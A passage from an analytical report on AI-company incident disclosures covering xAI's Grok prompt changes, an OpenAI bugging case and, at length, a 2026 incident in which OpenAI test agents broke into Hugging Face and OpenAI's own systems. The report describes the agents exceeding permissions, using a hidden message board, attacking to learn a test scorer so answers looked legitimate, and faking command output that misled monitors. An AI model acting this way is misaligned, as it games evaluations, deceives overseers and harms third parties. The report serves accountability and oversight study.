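xAI's explanation may well be true. A change made in the middle of the night fits someone who wanted to avoid colleagues, although engineers do work odd hours. The results were also so clumsy that it is hard to imagine a team testing the new prompt and approving it. And the explanation was not free of cost for xAI, which had to admit that one person could get past its controls and rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with a huge audience.

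The doubts arose because the February change protected Musk from criticism and the May change promoted a claim he had repeatedly spread. The Decoder's reporters interpreted this as xAI steering its chatbot towards its owner's politics, though they offered no direct evidence that Musk had ordered either change. An employee who wanted to please him could have made both changes without being told to.

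Calling a change "unauthorised" is therefore convenient for a company, because it admits a lapse in procedure but avoids the more damaging question of whether somebody senior wanted the change. xAI gave this explanation in February and again in May. If the first explanation was true, xAI had learned in February that an employee could alter the prompt without approval and had not fixed the problem by May. That reflects badly on its security even if nobody in charge knew about either change beforehand.

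Grok's own answers did not clarify what had happened. It told several users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it said no. A chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, but it can also make up a plausible one, and its replies are not evidence of who wrote the prompt or whether a manager approved it. The Decoder reports that X appears to have systematically deleted Grok's replies on the subject, removing some of the better evidence.

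### Has xAI kept its published prompts up to date?

xAI did publish the prompts, and for at least some months it updated them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of that non-profit's work on comparing AI developers, states that xAI regularly released the full text of the prompts for its range of Grok products. By November 2025 the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to requests from outside programmers. The institute gives the February incident the wrong year, but its comparison is still useful. It found no transparency at all about the system prompts of the leading models from Google DeepMind and Meta.

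xAI's public record of Grok's prompts has at least one important gap. In July 2025 Grok produced a series of antisemitic replies, which xAI later blamed partly on an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, could not find that instruction in the history of xAI's published prompts. Two months before the incident, xAI had promised to publish the prompts so that outsiders could see such changes. Willison attributed the omission to xAI copying prompts into the public record by hand, and suggested a system that would publish each new version automatically when it went live.

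It is fair to credit xAI with keeping the promise through much of 2025, with a serious lapse in July, but it is less clear whether it has kept it in 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, still listed the collection in May 2026, but the files can stay online long after they stop matching what Grok runs on.

Even a complete record of a chatbot's prompts would not reveal whether an insider had altered the model itself, which also affects the replies. After xAI withdrew the February change, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained milder than before. Tests in April gave the same result, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The company might have trained the model further or adjusted its output in some other way. When someone asked xAI to be open about such methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

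### What evidence would let outsiders check

A company that reports an unauthorised change makes several claims, and each needs different evidence. A well-run developer should already keep the records in this table.

| Question | Record that would help answer it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | The version history of the prompt, code or model | The company could edit the history before releasing it |
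| Whose account made the change? | Login records and change logs | Someone else may have used the account |
| Did anyone approve it? | Review records, the written rules on approval, messages with managers | A spoken instruction leaves no record |
| How much harm did it do? | Records of training jobs and the processors they used | Training runs also fail for innocent reasons |

A company can guard against suspicion that it edited the history by publishing a digital fingerprint of each version when that version goes into use. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and changing a single letter produces a different code. It reveals nothing about the contents. In a later dispute, the company hands over the text and anyone can check whether it matches the code published earlier. Published fingerprints would have exposed the gap that Willison found, provided that xAI's systems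 generated them automatically.

Login records are useful but rarely enough on their own. According to the former colleagues' statement, a member of the ByteDance team found suspicious code on one machine on 30 July 2024, and the records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in. Tian said he had just wanted to study the code. The team had no further proof and let the matter rest for the day. The company's security staff began to question him only the next day, when someone found a large number of suspicious files in his personal directory. Outsiders can't settle such a case from a press release that mentions login records, since the team couldn't settle it from the records themselves, even with full access to the system.

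The hardest claim to check is that nobody approved the change, because the company has to show that something did not happen. Even if a log shows that the change skipped the usual review, an executive may have asked for it in conversation. Whether a change is unauthorised also depends on the company's written rules. If they let the owner change the prompt whenever he likes, a change made by him or on his instructions could hardly be unauthorised. xAI has not published the rules that applied in May 2025.

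An outside reviewer could learn more than any published log would show by interviewing the employee and the managers, reading their messages, and seeing names that the company has good reason to keep from the public. The reviewer would then publish a short finding on whether the evidence supports the company's account. The reviewer must be able to decide which records to see and to publish a finding the company dislikes, and there will always be some doubt about both if the company selects and pays the reviewer. The closest thing to such a reviewer in either case was the Beijing court, which was independent of ByteDance. But a civil court decides only what it needs to in order to settle the claim, so it may never have ruled on whether the interference lasted ten days or five months.

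xAI could have done a good deal without hiring anyone. It says that it carried out a thorough investigation, so it presumably has the log entry for 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, the text of the change and some record of how the employee avoided the review. It could have published all three with the name removed. None of them would have shown conclusively that nobody senior was involved, but they would have let other people test the rest of its account.

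## The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting as AI agents, meaning they worked through long tasks by themselves, running commands and using software. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, nobody directed the agents to attack another company.

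Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and eventually disclosed that its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also let outside researchers examine some of its records, which neither ByteDance nor xAI is known to have done. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

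| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
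| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI corrects and extends its notice |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

Hugging Face cut the agents off on a Monday and published its first notice that Thursday. The notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that an intruder had got into part of the company's production systems over a weekend, reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and had checked that its published software was clean. It did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users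 to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

The notice was useful because Hugging Face separated what it had checked from what it was still checking. Many companies download models from the site, so tampering there could have spread to all of them. Hugging Face could largely rule that out on the first day, but said it did not yet know whether customer data had been affected.

Hugging Face was equally careful about attribution. It announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but said it didn't know which model powered them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Neither was right, because the model's developer had turned the safeguards down for a test, but nobody was misled, since Hugging Face had said it didn't know. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Hugging Face told both the public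 and the police, and it did so before it had identified the attacker.

Hugging Face did not disclose in its notice when the first alert came or when anyone responded. Among its repairs, it listed better alerts, so that a serious one would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend response had been slow.

Hugging Face also said in the notice that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker, so it had used an open-weight model on its own computers. It advised having such a model ready before an attack. This advice suits Hugging Face's business, since it is the main place where people get open-weight models, but it may still be good.

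### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received the alert about its research systems and traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, there was still no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

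Soon after the announcement, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Later evidence suggests OpenAI probably would have, because the alert came from its own systems and the stolen credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's records let the two companies confirm the link within a day.

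The public notice of 16 July also made it harder for OpenAI to settle the matter privately. By 20 July the attack was in the news, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first in which an AI agent had done the hacking. By then Hugging Face knew whose agents they were and could have published that itself. OpenAI still deserves some credit for announcing the next day that the agents were its own, because California's reporting law covers only a narrow set of incidents and did not require a report.

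### The two first notices compared

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three days after the attack ended | Eight days after the attack ended, and one day after OpenAI made the link |
| Who did it | AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI's own models, one of them already on sale |
| What they reached | Internal datasets, credentials and several groups of servers | Test solutions in a Hugging Face database, with no list of other data |
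| Admitted gaps | Effect on customers, identity of the model | Findings called preliminary, with no list of open questions |
| Advice to readers | Replace access tokens and check account activity | Apply for access to OpenAI's models for defensive work |
| Law enforcement | Told | Not mentioned |

OpenAI was far more certain than Hugging Face about who was responsible, as one would expect since the agents were its own. Hugging Face gave more information about almost everything else, even though it was the victim. OpenAI could have listed the questions it was still investigating before it had any answers.

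The Record noted that the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in. Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Both accounts turned out to describe parts of the same attack. The companies had been in contact since 20 July, so they could have explained this on 21 July, and security teams would not have had to reconcile the two versions themselves.

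OpenAI also left a misleading impression about how it had detected the attack. After describing how the models got into Hugging Face, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In August it explained that the alert of 19 July had concerned activity on its own systems that was not part of the chain of events leading to the attack. OpenAI had not noticed the attack while it was happening, or for a week afterwards.

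Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the July notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. This seems partly fair, since OpenAI gave the notice a title about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident, stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and invited defenders to apply to use them. But the second sentence of the main text identified its models as the attackers, which a company looking only for good publicity would be unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

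Three days later, neither company had given the exact dates of the attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, asked for a transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company was still investigating. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

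### Later corrections

Hugging Face answered its main open question in its technical timeline of 27 July. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, partly from logs it recovered from a server that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also read some technical records of search queries.

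Eleven days after the first notice, a customer could find out that its data was very probably safe. Hugging Face's first notice had not mentioned source code, but OpenAI reported in August that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also altered a private repository, although Hugging Face did not release or use the change.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI corrected its description of the more powerful of the two models, which it had called a "pre-release model" a week earlier. It said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that a few more accounts had been accessed in other tests.

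OpenAI's July statement about upcoming releases may be accurate, but it applied only to the Hugging Face intrusion, and readers didn't yet know about a separate break-in. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that another internal model had regained administrator access to one of the company's own services on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next major release, though OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model with different later training.

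The account of the agents' motive also changed. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI wrote on 21 July that "all evidence" suggested they were focused on finding a solution. In August, outside researchers concluded that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of first contacting one another. In the researchers' view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate.

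### The break-in at OpenAI and the missed warnings

OpenAI's staff disclosed much more at Black Hat on 5 August. According to Willison's timeline of the talk, agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI service since May and had accessed the internet without permission that month. He also reports that they kept attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

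OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August. The agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of research servers, obtained credentials for several internal systems, and created connections that may have exposed a small part of those systems to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

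OpenAI said that none of this had affected customer data or how its products worked. As in 2023, that assurance did not cover research secrets or model weights, which are the obvious concerns when an intruder controls research servers.

The company also described three occasions on which it could have acted sooner:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
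- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service that the agents were using. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

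OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July. But one team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it in June. A public notice could not have fixed this failure to pass on information within the company, but an internal rule on whom to tell might have.

OpenAI promptly told JFrog, which makes the software behind the service, about a flaw that the agents had exploited. The report, sent on 6 July, followed ordinary practice for flaws in another company's product and let JFrog begin work on a repair. Hugging Face received no warning. OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face users' credentials in May, in activity that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this in time to warn Hugging Face.

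This was the most valuable part of OpenAI's disclosure, because Hugging Face could not have learned it from its own logs. It was also embarrassing to publish. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers issued the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is an admission of fault and fits the facts better.

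The omission of these warnings from the first notice is harder to excuse. OpenAI may not have connected the events of May by 21 July. But its staff had dealt with the takeover of the internal service only 16 days earlier, and they had traced the June alert to the same test. OpenAI could have described those events in two sentences, which would have let readers know that there were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

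### What the outside researchers could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR tests AI models and their behaviour, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work. Greenblatt had posted a long public list of questions for OpenAI in July, so the company did not choose only friendly reviewers.

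METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, reading the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, gives the period as 7–13 July.

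They and OpenAI settled on seven questions, which covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation, any attempts at concealment, and whether the design of the test had contributed. None concerned what OpenAI's staff had done, so the questions did not cover how people responded to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, although both alerts fell within the dates under review. The remit also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, the agents' behaviour in training since May, and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

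Within those limits, the researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had first given the researchers about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they reported that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 more, with some overlap. They then traced a random sample of messages to check how much was still missing, which outsiders with only a finished report could not have done.

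The researchers also found that about 7% of the records contained false output, because agents had run one command while making it look as though they had run another. The cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI wrote in its own report, published the same day, that none of the manipulation attempts it had observed had affected the logs that ultimately reached its monitors. OpenAI may mean that its system accurately recorded whatever output came back, true or false. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so neither document resolves this apparent discrepancy.

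METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to search records far too long for three people to read. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The researchers could not run the prototype that did most of the hacking because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The researchers stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they depend on good relations with AI companies. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. The admission is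 to their credit, but it also shows that even an unpaid reviewer can feel pressure from the company under review.

The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it is not an independent check on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings or the damage to its own systems. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI says CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Such an arrangement often keeps an expert's detailed conclusions confidential.

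METR wants independent researchers to have a larger role than it had in this case. According to The Decoder, it has proposed that they lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved.

Other omissions have little to do with the reviewers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's technical report does not include the instructions its staff gave the agents. If OpenAI used one of ExploitGym's standard templates, printing it would have done no harm. If it wrote its own, readers would want to know whether the wording encouraged the agents to go to extremes. Forlini asked OpenAI and received no answer. The outside researchers' seven questions did cover the agents' instructions. OpenAI also identifies one of the affected services only as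 "Organization 1".

### Do technical details help imitators?

Hugging Face's timeline included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report contained almost none. Willison called the timeline a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", and criminals could learn from it as easily as security engineers could.

Several things reduced the danger. Before it published anything, Hugging Face had closed the holes the agents used. OpenAI did not name the faulty software in its first notice. When it did, on 28 July, JFrog had already issued a new version and credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Some companies are slow to install updates, and attackers can look for those companies, so it may be worth waiting a few weeks after a fix is available before publishing details.

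Defenders used the information quickly. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to rules that would detect it. Elastic has a commercial interest, but a customer could test the rules. OpenAI's notice of 21 July did not contain enough information for anyone to match the attack to rules in this way. Elastic also described the agents' route as familiar, which suggests that a skilled attacker would have learned little from the timeline. The agents' speed and number were new, but describing them helps someone planning a defence more than an attacker who lacks such models.

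On balance, publication seems better once the flaws have been repaired. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone has copied the attack, although a successful imitator probably wouldn't reveal the source of the idea. Much of what critics wanted from OpenAI in July, such as the dates of the attack and the staff's decision on 27 June to let a test continue, posed almost no risk of helping other attackers.

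OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the US law against computer hacking, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August. A lawyer might well advise a company in that position to say as little as possible. Avoiding prosecution could explain some of OpenAI's omissions, but it is a different aim from protecting the public from hackers.

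### Notices from Anthropic and to the Australian government

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic did not name them.

That may have been considerate, since a victim might reasonably want to decide for itself whether to disclose that an AI model had got past its defences. OpenAI withheld a name for "Organization 1" too. But the customers of an unnamed victim cannot ask it whether the intruder saw their data, and outsiders have only the responsible company's account. Hugging Face had named itself as the victim and published its own evidence, so people could compare the two accounts and find where they differed.

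On 10 September OpenAI notified the Australian government of an intrusion that had happened twelve weeks earlier, on 18 June. More than half of that time had passed before OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, and no disclosure rule can make a company report something it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI then took between ten and forty days to tell the government. In July, when Hugging Face already knew the answer, OpenAI had made a public announcement within a day of finding the evidence.

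## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder hidden in a conference room at one of the company's San Francisco offices. OpenAI called the FBI, which it had not done after the 2023 theft, but did not tell the public for 13 days. By then the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

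### From the discovery to the courtroom

Most of the dates up to the arrest come from the criminal complaint, which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports the indictment, and Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) gives the trial date.

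| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 September 2026 | Alfozan hides the recorder, according to prosecutors |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it during a sweep for listening devices |
| 5 October | A new camera films Alfozan apparently looking behind the television, and staff find a second recorder in a bag he left in another room |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests Alfozan and OpenAI dismisses him |
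| 13 October | The complaint becomes public, and OpenAI issues a statement |
| 19 October | A magistrate judge refuses bail |
| 27 October | A grand jury indicts Alfozan on one count |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty |
| 24 November | The same judge grants bail |
| 20 January 2027 | Trial date, which the defence plans to ask the court to postpone |

The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. The room had no camera at the time, so there is no footage of the installation. Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it.

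The complaint's strongest evidence linking Alfozan to the recorder may be a set of chatbot prompts. In late September, someone using an account associated with his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. Prompts from the same account contained the unique network address of the recorder that OpenAI later found. Prosecutors say the account shared identifiers with Alfozan's own account, but they may still have to persuade a jury that he typed the prompts.

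### What prosecutors claim and the defence denies

Prosecutors have made broader claims in court than the single charge covers.

| | Prosecutors | OpenAI | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorder | Charge him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations | Says a specific employee planted it | Pleads not guilty and calls the allegations out of character |
| What he obtained | Say he recorded dozens of meetings and had trade secrets on his computer | Has "no indications" that he improperly accessed weights, code or customer data | Expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory" |
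| Saudi Arabia, his home country | Describe contacts with officials and a royal, but have not charged him as a foreign agent | Says it referred the matter to the FBI | Says there is no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence |

Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, worried that Alfozan would leave the country. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had invited Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and he had booked one-way tickets for his family for 12 October. 凤凰网科技, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay bail of any amount, an offer the judge compared to a blank cheque. Alfozan's lawyer replied that his client was an immigrant who expected to become a US citizen within weeks.

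After the arrest, Alfozan's wife and baby son left without him. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military booked their flight. The defence says the man is her relative by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, 凤凰网科技 reports.

In mid-November, prosecutors admitted in court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. But on 23 November they reported finding more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, the recordings included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also said he had photographed a confidential document containing the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company.

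Tse released Alfozan the next day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier admission, because an engineer can have his employer's secrets on a computer without having stolen them. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors also told the court their investigation was incomplete.

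The defence describes Alfozan as an over-curious tinkerer who intended nothing worse. A tinkerer might well build a recorder to see whether it worked, but that explanation is hard to believe if he really recorded dozens of meetings.

The accounts also give different dates. OpenAI said the employee had planted the recorder "a few days earlier", and the indictment covers about 28 September to 5 October. But prosecutors now say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. One recorder could not have produced 160 hours of audio in the two or three days before OpenAI found it. If prosecutors are right about the recordings, he must have used another device or started earlier than OpenAI thought.

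### Why OpenAI told the FBI first

An announcement on 1 October would have warned whoever planted the recorder. OpenAI instead put a camera in the room, and four days later it filmed Alfozan apparently checking behind the television. This worked only because he presumably didn't know that anyone had found the recorder. A suspect who knew might have stayed away from the room, wiped his laptop or caught an earlier flight.

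Investigators also needed to find out whether he had accomplices. The prompts came from his wife's account, and OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building. Someone who thinks nobody suspects him may contact a partner or collect a recording while investigators are watching. Public reports mention no second suspect.

Waiting can also be fairer to the suspect. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out who had planted the device, and such an identification could be wrong. If the company had announced in the first week that an employee had planted a recording device, colleagues would have looked for someone who had suddenly gone on leave. By 13 October, Alfozan was facing specific allegations that he could answer in court. Fairness to the suspect is a good reason to withhold a name, but a weaker reason to keep the whole incident secret.

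*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the timing of Alfozan's dismissal with the FBI. OpenAI says that in the meantime it put him on leave, took his equipment and restricted his access to systems and parts of the office. Yet he allegedly got back into the conference room on 5 October, which Forlini calls a continued breakdown in security.

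That is fair if the restrictions were already in place. But OpenAI may have imposed them only after 5 October, perhaps because it or the FBI wanted to see what he would do. OpenAI could settle this by saying when it imposed the restrictions, which can hardly endanger the investigation now that Alfozan knows about the footage.

### What the delay cost

The delay did not harm most people, because users of OpenAI's products did not need to do anything. It could have harmed people whose conversations the recorder might have picked up. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and discussed business deals there. A company negotiating with OpenAI might have changed its plans if it had known someone could have been listening.

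OpenAI could have warned these people in confidence, although each warning would have increased the risk of a leak. The public doesn't know whether it did. According to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, the company recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, so it may have thought the device had captured nothing. But OpenAI also said the recorder could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring, so the lack of files was poor evidence that nobody had the audio.

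A warning would also have helped other AI developers, who could have searched their own meeting rooms. The FBI could have warned them privately, without naming OpenAI or the suspect.

The most serious risk was that Alfozan remained free for nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, possibly with the recordings on his laptop. But a public announcement would not have put him in custody, and he remained free mainly because the FBI needed time to make an arrest. Forlini reported on 13 October that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

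OpenAI was probably right to wait until the arrest to disclose the device. It had less reason to stay silent for the next four days, which included a weekend, but the arrest had also reduced the danger. Some disclosure laws allow a delay when the police request one.

### What "no indications" means

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" of the employee "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". It added "at this time", a sensible qualification two weeks into an investigation. But the wording doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI had checked, because a company could honestly write the same sentence after an hour of checking or after a month.

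The word "inappropriately" also matters because, as an engineer, Alfozan presumably had permission to read a good deal of OpenAI's code. If he read a file that his job allowed him to open and later described it to someone else, OpenAI's logs might show nothing that looked inappropriate.

The list also leaves out conversations, which a hidden recorder captures. Prosecutors' later claims about the meetings, the photographed document and the trade-secret material are all consistent with OpenAI's sentence. OpenAI's assurance about customer data after the 2023 breach had a similar gap.

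OpenAI could turn its sentence into a finding by stating:

- which systems it checked, and whether it went back to July 2025, when Alfozan joined
- whether their logs would have recorded someone copying data, given that no log records a person photographing a screen
- whether the search covered his personal laptop, phone and online accounts
- who carried out the search, and when they finished

The search would be easiest for the weights. Few people should need to copy them, so OpenAI could check every access since July 2025 and report that none was his. For source code, it would have to compare what he opened with what his work required, and some cases would require judgement. OpenAI probably can't complete the search alone, because investigators have searched his laptop and may not yet have shared everything they found.

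OpenAI was less cautious in calling the recorder "sophisticated". According to the L.A. Times, the hardware was a $24 circuit board from Amazon. OpenAI may have meant the encryption and the hidden data transfer, which someone could have programmed on a cheap board. Still, the description makes the lapse sound more excusable and the detection more impressive. OpenAI also presented the case as an example of how AI can help with security, though its staff had found the recorder by searching the room.

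### Staff warnings about OpenAI's security

Several former employees told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

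They complained mainly that too many employees had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access to it could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, the company's messaging system. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which it tests new models.

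Reuters also reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner shared his 2023 memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with board members after a hacker took details of the GPT-4 model. This supports the view that he was referring to the staff forum breach, but does not show whether he joined OpenAI before or after it.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository does not contain model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive had taken charge of securing OpenAI's systems, and one said the executive moved a quarter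 of the company's production engineers to that work in August.

The Alfozan case partly supports each side. OpenAI searches its meeting rooms, and it found the recorder two days after it was allegedly installed. But prosecutors say Alfozan asked an internal AI tool where executives met, and looked for details of OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. If an engineer with no part in those meetings could get answers, the staff complaints about access had some merit.

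An outside test supports them more directly. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the large code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems too, and had reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models.

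Companies need employees to report such weaknesses, but their rules on confidential information can discourage them from doing so. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*, the researchers argued that such abrupt dismissals could make staff less willing to raise safety concerns. There is no sign that the dismissals were connected to the recorder.

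### The conviction of Google engineer Linwei Ding

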